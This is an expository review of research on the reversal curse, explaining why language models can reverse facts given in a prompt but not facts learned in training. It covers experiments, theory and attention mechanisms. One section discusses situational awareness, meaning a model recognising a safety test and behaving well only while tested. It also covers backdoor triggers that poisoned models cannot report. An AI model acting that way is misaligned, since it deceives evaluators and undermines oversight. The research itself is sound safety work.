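# The reversal curse: why language models reverse facts in a prompt but not facts learned in training

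## The original experiments: reversing a fact from the prompt and from training

The reversal curse is the failure of a language model trained on a fact in one order, "A is B", to produce A when asked about B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the failure in *The Reversal Curse* and ran the experiments that most later work starts from. They also found that a model that can't reverse a fact it learned in training can usually do so when the fact is in the prompt.

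One fact in their dataset is that Daphne Barrington, a fictional person, directed "A Journey Through Time". There are two ways to give a language model this fact. One is to put it in the prompt, the text the model receives as input, followed by the question "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" The model processes the fact and the question together, but the model itself doesn't change, so it retains nothing about Barrington afterwards. Researchers call this in-context learning.

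The other way is training. A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. The smallest model that Berglund and colleagues used has 350 million of them, and the largest has 175 billion. During training, the model processes text from left to right and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). This is called next-token prediction. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Most of this happens in pretraining, on an enormous collection of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. If someone fine-tunes a model on the Barrington sentence, whatever the model retains of it is in the weights (hence "in-weights learning"), and the sentence itself is not in the prompt when the model is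 asked the question.

### Fine-tuning on invented celebrities

For their first experiment, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent pairs of names and descriptions, which they divided at random into three subsets of 30 facts. In one subset the name always came before the description, as in the Barrington sentence. In another the description always came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne." Facts in the third subset appeared in both orders, though never in the same document. Each fact had 30 paraphrases in each order used for it, for a total of 3,600 short documents.

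The both-orders subset was used only for training. It was meant to help models learn that facts in this dataset can be stated in either order. The people had to be fictitious because otherwise the experimenters couldn't know in which order a model had seen each fact.

The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 models on these documents, then asked about each fact that appeared in only one order, using ten phrasings that were not in the training data. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly. The largest model, GPT-3-175B, scored as follows.

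| Order of the fact in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% partly reflects the scoring rather than weak learning, since a model can reproduce a name word for word more easily than a long description. The scoring doesn't explain the results in the right-hand column. For the facts with the name first, a reverse question asks for a name, the easier kind of answer, and the model got none of them right.

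Exact matching can miss a weak link from the film back to Barrington, because at temperature zero, the setting used here, the model outputs only the most probable continuation. So Berglund and colleagues also measured $P(n \mid d)$, the probability that the model assigns to the name $n$ after a prompt containing the description $d$. If training on "n is d" taught the model anything about the reverse direction, $\log P(n \mid d)$ should on average exceed $\log P(n_r \mid d)$, where $n_r$ is a wrong name picked at random from the dataset. They averaged each quantity over the ten phrasings for each of the 30 facts and compared the two samples with a paired t-test for a difference in means and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any difference in distribution.

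Three training runs at each of four model sizes gave twelve comparisons, and neither test found a significant difference in any of them. In eleven of the twelve, the correct name was on average slightly less probable than the random one, so there was no overall preference for the correct name that a larger sample might have made significant.

None of the variations tested made much difference. Results in the reverse direction were flat from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Sweeps over learning rates and batch sizes did not help, and Llama-7b, from Meta's Llama-1 family, failed in the same way. The training data had included paraphrases and examples of facts stated in both orders from the start. After training on a larger dataset of 40,000 documents, with 100 facts per subset and 100 paraphrases of each fact, GPT-3-350M scored 99.9% on description-first facts in the trained direction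 and 0.0% in reverse.

They also tried prompt tuning, which uses gradient descent to adjust a short sequence of artificial input vectors while leaving the model's weights unchanged. The training data consisted of 30 variations of a single fact about Daphne Barrington. Afterwards, Llama-7b was no more likely to predict her name from her own description than from other people's descriptions.

Another experiment used instructions instead of facts. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-1 models of three sizes on sentences of the form "Answer with *X* when you see *Q*", where the answer precedes the question, and then asked them the questions. Of the 1,100 question-answer pairs, 1,000 also appeared in the training data as plain questions followed by their answers, which gave the models many examples of how to follow the instructions. On the other 100 pairs, which the models had seen only as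 instructions, they scored below 7%, which Berglund and colleagues attributed to chance. When the instructions put the question first, accuracy was above 80%.

The basic failure has held up in later work, although Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that a setup nobody has tried could always overturn a negative result. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports reverse accuracy at or near zero for Llama-3.2-1B, a newer small model, after fine-tuning on husband-wife and parent-child pairs in one order only. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) adds a control that the earlier work lacked, using artificial knowledge graphs to separate word order from the meaning of inverse relations (for instance, that "parent of" is the inverse of "child of"). It attributes the failure to word order. When the training data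 showed facts in both orders, forward and reverse accuracy were nearly identical.

### The same facts in the prompt

*The Reversal Curse* gives the in-context experiment only half a page in an appendix. Each prompt contained three worked examples, then a new fact, a question about that fact in the opposite order, and the start of an answer ("The person you are asking for is") for the model to complete. The models were ordinary GPT-3 models with no fine-tuning on the celebrities. The versions with 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters scored 100% in both directions. The 350-million-parameter version scored 100% on facts given name first and 96.67% on the others, or one miss in 30.

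The prompt test that gave this 100% and the fine-tuning test that gave 0% differ in more than where the fact is stored. The fine-tuned model had to learn about 90 invented people from thousands of documents without mixing them up, while the prompted model had to use only one relevant sentence. The prompt also included three demonstrations of the task, which the fine-tuned model did not get at test time, and it already contained the words of the answer. When a prompt states "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" and then asks who the director is, repeating the last person named gives the right answer every time, even if the model has no grasp of who directed what.

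Dataset size is probably the least important of these differences, since the prompt-tuning test involved only one fact and still failed. Missing demonstrations also seem a poor explanation, because the instruction experiment included 1,000 examples, though examples seen in training may not have the same effect as examples in a prompt. Copying is harder to rule out, and a fairer test would include a wrong name that the model could copy by mistake. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) uses a test of this kind, in which a sentence states who is whose father and the score is the log-probability of the right name minus that of the wrong one. On reversed questions, small models of the GPT-2 type can favour the wrong name, but the larger model Mistral seems not to. Models therefore learn to reverse a fact in the prompt once they have had enough pretraining, and the near-perfect GPT-3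 scores come from an easy version of the task. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reduced the difference in dataset size by placing the whole training dataset in the prompt.

### Real people and real facts

Experiments with invented celebrities are well controlled, but they don't show whether anyone would notice the problem in ordinary use. Berglund and colleagues therefore took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, to name their parents. It answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. They then gave it each parent's name and asked for a child. GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but it could not name Tom Cruise as her son. Across all the pairs, it named the celebrity 33% of the time.

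Those two percentages have different bases. The 33% covers only pairs whose parent GPT-4 had already supplied, so its forward score on this set is 100% by construction. The 33% is also generous because the model had ten tries per question and needed only one correct answer. A figure caption elsewhere in the paper gives GPT-4's score on the child question as 28%.

The gap is large by either count, but it is indirect evidence for the reversal curse because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was pretrained on. Web pages presumably mention Cruise's mother in articles about him far more often than they mention him in articles about her. That would fit the reversal curse well, but Berglund and colleagues could not check it. They also worried that the gap arose because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals. This explanation is less likely because Llama-1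 models without any such training showed the same asymmetry.

How often a name appears in the training data is another confounder. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) counted how often names occur in the public pretraining data of the OLMo models. They then tested symmetric relations such as "sibling", where both directions use the same wording. OLMo2-13B accepted that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona but rejected that Raul has a sibling named Diego. In general, the models recognised a fact more readily when it ran from a common name to a rare one, and there was no significant asymmetry when both names were common. "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" runs in the favoured direction, from common to rare, so some of GPT-4's trouble with the reverse questions may reflect how rarely the parents' names appeared in its training data. It is hard to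 tell how much, because He and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions that included both names, which is a different task from producing a name unaided.

The gap is much smaller in newer models than in GPT-4. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A direct question asks for the entity that comes later in the Wikipedia passage, and a reverse question asks for the earlier one. For example, Wikipedia's article on the Scottish band Love and Money names the band before its bassist Bobby Paterson, so "Which band did Paterson form?" is a reverse question. The comparison covers only facts that a model could complete when shown the opening of the original passage. On these, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse questions without reasoning first. Letting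 it reason before answering cut the difference from 9 points to 2. Without reasoning, 12 of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. This pattern held when Calderon and colleagues included the facts that models could not complete, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people with people.

The 74% doesn't prove that GPT-5 can reverse what it learned in training, because facts also appear online in orders other than Wikipedia's. If the training data included a profile of Paterson, for example, it also included this fact in the reverse order. The 9-point gap remains despite this incidental help.

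Calderon and colleagues also report that when the questions were multiple choice, the reverse direction was no harder than the direct one, and for nine models it was easier. They conclude that the association exists in both directions and that the models merely fail to recall it in one. They may be right, but we would also expect the models to succeed at multiple choice if the link ran only forward, from band to bassist. The list of options puts the band's name back into the prompt, so a model could check each candidate in that direction.

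### Training from scratch, and a look at pretraining

The reversal curse is unlikely to be limited to fine-tuning, which adds relatively few new facts to an already trained model. The evidence comes from independent work that appeared within days of *The Reversal Curse*. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on synthetic biographies of 100,000 people, each giving the person's name first and then six attributes such as birth date, university and employer. They also trained the models on reverse questions, with answers, about half of these people, so that the format would be familiar, and tested the models on the other half.

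Accuracy at naming a person from their attributes was close to zero, even on the easiest task, in which the question listed all six attributes and asked only for a first name. It was also close to zero when the training data included five differently worded biographies of each person, with the sentences shuffled. Models pretrained on such varied biographies answer forward questions about single attributes with better than 96% accuracy, so they had learned the information. Neither larger models nor datasets describing millions of people improved accuracy. Accuracy did rise when the biographies themselves placed the name after some of the attributes, but Allen-Zhu and Li note that the task is then no longer a reversal.

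Allen-Zhu and Li also give an example from GPT-4, which could supply the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time but the preceding sentence only 0.8%. Few people could recite a novel's sentences in reverse order either, and Allen-Zhu and Li base their conclusion on the synthetic data.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) provided evidence about ordinary pretraining in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, a project led from Anthropic. An influence function estimates how a model's probability for an output would change if a given passage were added to its training data, without retraining the model. The researchers applied the method to pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters. They noticed that the passages with the most influence on "The first President of the United States was George Washington" nearly always mentioned the office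 before Washington.

To test this in a controlled setting, they made up a president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia, and measured how much various sentences influenced the model's probability of completing "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with his name. Rewording a sentence hardly changed its influence as long as the name came last, but putting the name first reduced it sharply. The remaining influence was just as large when they deleted the words about the presidency, so it came from the name alone. The effect extends to translation. For a prompt that asks for Mandarin after English, one training passage with the English first had an influence of 0.116. Swapping the two languages reduced this to 0.030, not far above the 0.020 for a passage in Mandarin alone.

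Influence functions only estimate what training would do, and the estimates hold only for small changes to a model's existing weights. The method also covers only the network's multilayer perceptron layers. Grosse and colleagues leave open the possibility that a model might learn to generalize across word orders through larger reorganisations during training, which influence functions cannot detect.

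## Comparing the two routes with the same facts

In the original results, a model can reverse "A is B" when it reads the sentence in its prompt, but not after training on the same sentence. These results suggest that the model has the necessary logic, and that the fault lies in how training stores the fact or how the model retrieves it. Berglund and colleagues make the first point themselves, arguing that a failure to understand deduction can't explain the reversal curse because GPT-4 infers "B is A" from its prompt perfectly well. They also mention a third possibility, that a model might infer "B is A" during training and still not produce it when asked, because language models learn to predict what people would write.

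The inference depends on both premises holding for the same facts and the same questions, which the original tests did not ensure.

### The whole dataset in the prompt

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues made a closer comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They used two groups of celebrities from *The Reversal Curse*, one described only with the name first and the other in both orders. They fine-tuned Gemini on these facts in one condition, and in the other they put the entire dataset in the prompt and told the model to use it.

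Each test question gave a description from the name-first group. The researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to four names, the right one and three wrong ones picked at random. The question did not list the four names.

With the dataset in its prompt, Gemini chose correctly almost every time, but after fine-tuning, its accuracy was near zero. Repeating the last person named no longer works when the prompt names many other people, so the prompt result is much better evidence of reversal than the original prompt test.

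The second score is lower than the 25% a model would get by guessing, which is roughly what Gemini scored before fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model preferred names it had been trained to output, whatever the question. In the name-first group, each sentence starts with the name, so the model learns to output the description that follows. Names from the both-orders group also appear after descriptions, so the model learns to output those names too. If a question included one of them among its wrong options, the model chose it.

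Splitting the score into two parts makes the problem clearer. For a name $n$ and a description $d$,

$$\log P(n \mid d) = \log P(n) + \log \frac{P(n \mid d)}{P(n)}.$$

The first term is the model's general tendency to answer such questions with $n$. The second is what this particular description adds. The reversal curse is a claim about the second term, but fine-tuning also changes the first, and by different amounts for different names. A weak link from description to name could therefore exist even if the right name were less probable than the other name in every comparison. The same effect may explain why, in *The Reversal Curse*, the right name was usually slightly less probable than a random one. Many of the random names belonged to people whose descriptions came before their names in the training data.

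Other evidence avoids this confound. The prompt-tuning test in *The Reversal Curse* compared the probability of one name after different descriptions, so the first term cancels out, and the model still showed no link between the name and its description. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained a newer Gemini model to output all the names without any description, and fine-tuning on the facts still didn't produce reversals. These results support the second premise, but the near-zero score from Gemini 1.5 Flash is poor evidence for it.

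### Limits of learning from the prompt

Lampinen and colleagues also built a test in which the answer is a comparison instead of a name. Its facts compare made-up things, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon". The model must choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". Both options contain the same two names, so a preference for trained names doesn't help the model choose, and copying "more dangerous" from the original sentence gives the wrong answer. In-context learning still beat fine-tuning, but its accuracy was lower and its lead smaller than on the celebrity facts.

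The researchers suspected that the nonsense words were lowering in-context accuracy, and it fell considerably when they replaced only the celebrities' names with nonsense. On the largest datasets, they put only one document in eight into the prompt, partly because the documents repeated each other and partly because longer prompts caused more interference. The two conditions therefore don't always contain the same amount of text.

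Model size also matters. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B sometimes did worse with the dataset in its prompt than after fine-tuning. This happened, for example, on syllogisms, such as inferring that dogs are warm-blooded from "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded" (with nonsense words in place of the real ones).

This suggests that models learn to use a prompt flexibly. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) provides direct evidence, using a test equivalent to the following problem. Red circles and red squares have one label, and blue squares have another. Which label should a blue circle get? Someone who applies the simplest rule, that colour decides the label, will give it the same label as the blue squares. Someone who compares it with the examples will have no clear choice, because it resembles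 a red circle as much as a blue square.

Chan and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) from scratch on artificial data. The models followed the rule when they had learned the examples in their weights, but split evenly between the two labels when the examples were in the prompt. If anything, this is the opposite of what the celebrity experiments would lead us to expect.

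A pretrained language model with 70 billion parameters, however, partly followed the rule in context, while a version with 1 billion parameters hardly did. Chan and colleagues could also make a small transformer follow rules in context by training it on sequences that required them. They did not test in-weights learning in the pretrained models, so their experiments don't show which route is more rule-based there, but they do show that this depends on the training data. Gemini's success with the celebrities reflects what it learned in pretraining, and we can't assume that every transformer would do the same.

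### Strict reversals and connected facts

The second premise also needs a qualification, because fine-tuned models sometimes reverse facts. Lampinen and colleagues built a hierarchy of 110 animal and object categories, based on real ones, and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. The training data was 2,200 short articles about this hierarchy. Each wrong option in the test was true of something else in the hierarchy, so the model couldn't rule it out just because its words had never appeared in that kind of sentence.

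Here fine-tuning alone gave above-chance accuracy on reversals, although in-context learning was still better. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other facts helped. Suppose the training data include "birds include eagles", and the test is "eagles are a type of bird". If the data also include "eagles have wings", the model can link eagles to birds through wings. This isn't a valid deduction, since bats have wings too, but it makes "bird" more likely.

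Chaudhry and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of reversal. In a strict reversal, the model can reach the answer only by inverting the trained fact. In a non-strict reversal, it can also reach the answer by combining other trained facts. The celebrity questions are strict because nothing else in the training data connects Daphne Barrington's film to her name. Reversals of facts about real people are often non-strict, which makes them a poor test of the reversal curse.

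Models can fail to reverse even connected facts. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3 4B with ordinary next-token prediction on the celebrities, the nonsense comparisons and the category hierarchy. Reversal accuracy was near zero on all three. They required the model to produce the answer, whereas Lampinen and colleagues only compared the probabilities of a few options. Comparing probabilities would reveal a slight preference for the right answer that could easily go unnoticed when the model has to produce it. The models also differed, so the test format may not fully explain the different results.

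### When the question contains both names and descriptions

A multiple-choice question is an intermediate case. The prompt contains both the person's name and the description, but the fact that connects them is still only in the weights. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on the celebrity facts, leaving out the people described in both orders. They then asked open questions, which they scored by word overlap with the right answer, and multiple-choice questions with four options. The table gives the range across the six models.

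| Order in training | The question gives | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | Description | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | Description | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |
| Description first | Name | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |

For name-first facts, listing the options almost removes the reversal curse. Models that could hardly ever produce the name from the description could pick it from a list about 70% of the time. Surprisingly, listing the options made the models worse on description-first facts. They usually gave the right name when asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies", but did no better than guessing when that name was one of four options.

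Lin and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards starting from names. They told four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before answering. Between 70% and 100% of the recalled facts had a name as their subject, even when the question asked about a description and the only names were in the options. One model that had learned the composer's description before his name wrote that Xavier Pendleton, a wrong option, had composed "Abyssal Melodies", and then chose him. They also analysed attention inside the models and found that names influenced the final choice more than descriptions did.

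The pattern in the table makes sense if the models start from the names in the options. A model can then check each option by recalling that person's description, which works after name-first training but fails after description-first training because it reverses the trained direction. After description-first training, the model could instead recall the name from the description and look for it in the list, but it apparently doesn't. Extending training from 3 epochs (passes through the data) to 20 did not help, and practice with multiple-choice questions about other people improved performance only on those people.

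Lin and colleagues conclude, as Calderon and colleagues did from their Wikipedia questions, that models understand that A and B are the same person but have trouble recalling facts backwards. The same objection applies, because forward recall is enough to explain these successes. The results do rule out the simpler explanation that models just pick the name that occurred alongside the description in training. If they did, facts that put the description first would work equally well, and they don't.

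Lampinen and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash with four names per question and found near-zero accuracy, but the model couldn't read the options before answering. Lin and colleagues put the options in the prompt and got about 70% on similar facts. The models differ, but a trained fact can evidently help with reverse questions, depending on which part of the fact the prompt contains.

### Inferences that training does support

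Other experiments show that models can draw conclusions from facts that appeared in their training data but not in the prompt, without writing out any reasoning. This is called out-of-context reasoning. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, studied it with descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, such as "The Pangolin AI answers in German". They fine-tuned models on these descriptions, without examples of the chatbots' answers, and then asked the models to answer as Pangolin would.

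Repeating each description 300 times did not work. GPT-3-175B scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise in the scoring. It scored 17% when trained on 300 paraphrases instead of copies. In a harder version, one document stated that a company called Latent had released Pangolin, another stated that Pangolin answers in German, and the prompt mentioned only Latent's assistant. The best model scored only 9%. Still, with one version of the prompt, GPT-3 answered in German most of the time, which is hard to explain unless it combined the two facts.

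This is consistent with the reversal curse. A model that reads about Latent's assistant can go from Latent to Pangolin and then from Pangolin to German, using each fact in the order the training documents stated it. Some paraphrases also put German first ("Want German? Talk to Pangolin"), so the data included both orders of that fact.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, found a more impressive example. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and a hidden large city, such as Paris, identified only by a label like "City 50337". None of the known cities was within 2,000 kilometres of the hidden one. The model named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time on average. It also learned simple functions from pairs of inputs and outputs, without seeing any definitions, and could then work out an input from an output.

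Treutlein and colleagues suggest two reasons why the reversal curse may not apply to inverting a function. The functions are simple, unlike the arbitrary link between an invented person and a film, and the model already knows from pretraining how to invert functions. If it has worked out that a function adds 14, it can subtract 14 without having stored any input-output pair backwards, so this is a non-strict reversal in the terms used above. However, the models could also give a function's name, a random string of letters, when told what the function does. The link between name and function is arbitrary, and neither reason explains how the models could recall it in reverse.

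In these experiments, fine-tuning beat in-context learning. The comparison was uneven, because GPT-3.5 had at most 200 examples in its prompt and up to 32,000 relevant ones in training. However, going from 10 to 200 examples in the prompt hardly helped. The researchers hadn't tried to optimise the prompts, and GPT-4 did better in context than GPT-3.5. Still, the advantage of the prompt in reversal tests doesn't carry over to every task, because finding one relevant sentence is different from estimating a hidden value from thousands of observations.

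Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, give a clearer account of when out-of-context reasoning works. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about invented people. The data gave a city for every person but a language for only a fifth of them. If the Paris residents whose language was given spoke French, the models inferred that the other Paris residents did too. In all five models, the right language ranked first or very near first among ten candidates.

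The models also usually ranked the implied answer near the top when the links made no sense, as when the researchers paired cities with the wrong languages or places with programming languages. Four examples per group could be enough to produce this effect. This apparent reasoning may therefore be a learned association between two attributes, which is useful when it is true but produces false claims when it isn't.

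Huang and colleagues reproduce the effect in a transformer with a single attention layer. Its output depends on the product of two matrices, $W_O W_V^\top$. When gradient descent trains the two matrices separately, it favours a product with a small nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values). This product reuses the same structure for different people, so when the model learns that a new person lives in Paris, it also infers that the person speaks French. A model trained with the product as a single matrix learns the stated facts but doesn't make this inference.

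A strict reversal gives the model no such help. The people described in both orders show that facts can be reversed, but they don't help the model identify Daphne Barrington as the name that belongs with "A Journey Through Time".

### What models can learn about themselves

The limits of out-of-context reasoning matter for safety testing because training data contain much about AI models, including how developers test them. *Taken out of context* studies this kind of reasoning as a component of situational awareness. A model is situationally aware if it knows it is a model, can tell whether it is in training, testing or deployment, and applies this knowledge to itself. Such a model could recognise a safety test and behave well only during the test.

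One experiment in the paper is a toy version of this risk. The researchers rewarded a Llama-1 model for writing positive film reviews, with a much larger reward for answering in German. The prompt mentioned Pangolin but not the larger reward. A model already trained on the descriptions of Pangolin soon wrote 88% of its answers in German, while a control model trained on the same data without those descriptions never found the larger reward. Because Pangolin's name was in the prompt, the first model again needed only forward recall.

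A model may need to reverse what it learned in training to report on its own behaviour. Suppose someone trains a model to misbehave whenever a secret phrase, or trigger, appears. The model learns to produce the misbehaviour when given the trigger, but an investigator who asks what sets off the misbehaviour needs it to name the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) tests whether adding reversed examples to the training data solves this problem. Outside a few restricted cases, the models still couldn't reliably report their triggers, so word order is probably not the only obstacle. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, worked considerably better.

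A model can also follow a rule long before it can describe it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), accurate self-reports emerged abruptly, long after the models could make the corresponding decisions. Even fluent self-descriptions may contain little information about the particular model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. The correlation between the predictions and the models' behaviour was only 0.04. Showing the models the test items raised it to 0.24, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. Their answers about themselves could therefore come largely from general knowledge of how AI systems behave.

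## Why training stores one direction while a prompt can be read in both

Training a language model on "A is B" makes B more probable after A but seems to have almost no effect on the probability of A after B. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains why, using a model small enough to work through by hand.

### One training step

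Their simplest model reads one token $x$ and predicts the next. It represents each token by a vector, called an embedding, and gives each candidate $y$ the score

$$s(y \mid x) = x^\top \Theta\, y,$$

where $\Theta$ is a matrix of weights. To turn the scores into probabilities, the model exponentiates each one and divides by the total.

Suppose there are only four tokens, A, B, C and D, and each embedding is one-hot, with a 1 in one place and zeros everywhere else. The score of $y$ after $x$ is then a single entry of the matrix, $\Theta_{xy}$. Row A contains the score of each token after A, and row B contains the score of each token after B.

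Start with $\Theta = 0$, so that every probability is 0.25, and train on A followed by B with a learning rate of 1. One step of gradient descent changes row A by

$$\Delta\Theta_{Ay} = \mathbf{1}[y = B] - p(y \mid A),$$

which is 0.75 for B and −0.25 for each of the other three tokens. The new probability of B after A is

$$p(B \mid A) = \frac{e^{0.75}}{e^{0.75} + 3e^{-0.25}} \approx 0.48.$$

The probability of A after B stays at 0.25 because it depends only on row B, which is still all zeros. More training on the same pair pushes $p(B \mid A)$ towards 1 but does not change row B.

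Training on other pairs in both orders doesn't help either. "C D" and "D C" change rows C and D, but row B changes only when B is the input. This fits the celebrity experiments, in which training on 30 facts stated both ways didn't help the model reverse the rest.

Real embeddings are not one-hot. In general, a step with learning rate $\eta$ adds $\eta\, a\,(b - \bar v)^\top$ to $\Theta$, where $a$ and $b$ are the embeddings of A and B, and $\bar v$ is the average embedding weighted by the model's current predictions. The score of A after B therefore changes by

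$$\eta\,(b \cdot a)\,\big((b - \bar v) \cdot a\big),$$

which is zero if $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and Zhu and colleagues' theorem covers this case. It assumes that the model trains on every pair but one in both orders. With high probability, the loss on the missing reverse then stays high however far the training loss falls. More exactly,

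$$\frac{L_{\text{rev}}(t)}{L_{\text{rev}}(0)} \geq \left(\frac{L(t)}{L(0)}\right)^{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like if the embeddings have enough dimensions. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, for example, a thousandfold fall in the training loss allows the reverse loss to fall by at most 7%.

Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences, "A → B" and "B ← A". The probability of the right answer approaches 1 in the trained direction but never rises above chance in the other.

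Both models are much simpler than a real transformer, and both treat each entity as a single token. In the bilinear model, the embeddings are fixed and a sentence has two tokens. In the one-layer model, all the effective weights start at zero and the arrow has no influence on the answer, so the model couldn't apply a rule about inverse relations even if it had one. A real transformer learns its embeddings and passes every fact through the same layers, so training on one fact can affect predictions about another. The proofs show that next-token prediction on "A is B" doesn't itself push the model towards the reverse, but they don't rule out a deep network learning the reverse in some other way.

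Zhu and colleagues also tested a deeper model, a 24-layer transformer trained from scratch on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one order. On the reversed forms of those 60 pairs, which it had not seen in training, the model did no better than guessing uniformly at random.

### How attention can answer a reverse question

A transformer computes a vector at every token position, and components called attention heads copy information between positions. A head compares a query computed at the current position with a key computed at each earlier one, and copies most from the positions that match best. Information can flow only from earlier positions to later ones, but this is enough to answer a reverse question about a fact in the prompt:

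1. The prompt states that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". The title comes after the name, so attention can copy information about Barrington into the vectors at the title's position.
2. The question repeats the title, and a head matches it with the earlier occurrence.
3. Attention uses what it finds there to bring Barrington's name to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

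The best-known circuit of this kind works forwards. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied the reverse, which they call an anti-induction head. One head first copies each token into the next position. The anti-induction head then finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieves the preceding token, which was copied there. When the researchers disabled these heads, models could no longer copy a string backwards but could still copy it forwards.

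They also found that models don't read a prompt equally well in both directions. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models were consistently better at naming the character to the right of a given character than the one to its left. The architecture doesn't require this difference, and fine-tuning GPT-2 on the tasks largely removed it. Pretraining on ordinary text apparently builds circuits for both directions, but stronger ones for the forward direction.

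Sentences about people are a little more complicated than strings of characters. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used prompts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" The answer, "Ann", comes before "pie", the word given in the question, as in a reversal test. The researchers ran a model on two prompts, copied the vector at the last token from one run into the other, and observed how the answer changed.

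For questions like this one, models relied heavily on a pointer, which is a reference to Ann's position that the model retrieves using the word "pie" and then follows to fetch "Ann". In one check on a small Gemma model, researchers transplanted a pointer into a new prompt that didn't contain the word it referred to, and the model didn't produce that word. When they made the transplant one layer later, after the model had fetched the word, the model did produce it. The models also used each clause's position in the list, but with 20 clauses this was reliable only near the beginning and the end.

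So step 3 may involve following a reference rather than copying a name already stored with the title. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found heads that copy whole words instead of single tokens, so names made of several tokens need not be an obstacle. None of these experiments used the celebrity prompts, so it is an inference that models answer the Barrington question in the same way.

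The same attention heads operate during training, yet they don't help the model learn the reverse direction. When a model trains on the Barrington sentence, the vectors at the title may well contain information about her. But the training loss at that point depends only on what follows the title, so gradient descent doesn't train the model to produce her name from the title.

### Training a model to fill in blanks

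If models fail to reverse facts because training never requires them to predict A from B, a training method that does require this should help. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested two such methods. One was masked language modelling, which hides random tokens and trains the model to recover them from the words on both sides. They applied it to BERT-Large, an older model built for this kind of training. Gemma-3 4B processes text only from left to right, so they put a copy of the text with some tokens masked before the full text and trained the model to reproduce the full text.

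On the celebrity data, BERT reached 86.4% reversal accuracy and Gemma reached 45.0%, whereas Gemma's accuracy was almost zero after ordinary next-token training. On the nonsense comparisons, BERT reached 60.2% and Gemma 16.7%. The two models differ in size, architecture and pretraining, so we can't tell from the gap between them which form of masking is better.

The researchers then repeated the training without ever masking A. The models still had to predict B and the words between A and B, with A visible, but reversal accuracy fell to 0% on both datasets. In a related test, the researchers never masked B, and the model couldn't produce B even in the forward direction. It had used B to predict other words throughout training without learning to output it.

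Masking could work by giving the model a single record of the fact that it can use from either end, or by adding a second record, from B to A. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the model's internal vectors when it answered a forward question and the corresponding reverse question. If both answers drew on a single record, these vectors should be closer to each other than to the vectors for unrelated facts. They were not noticeably close in either model.

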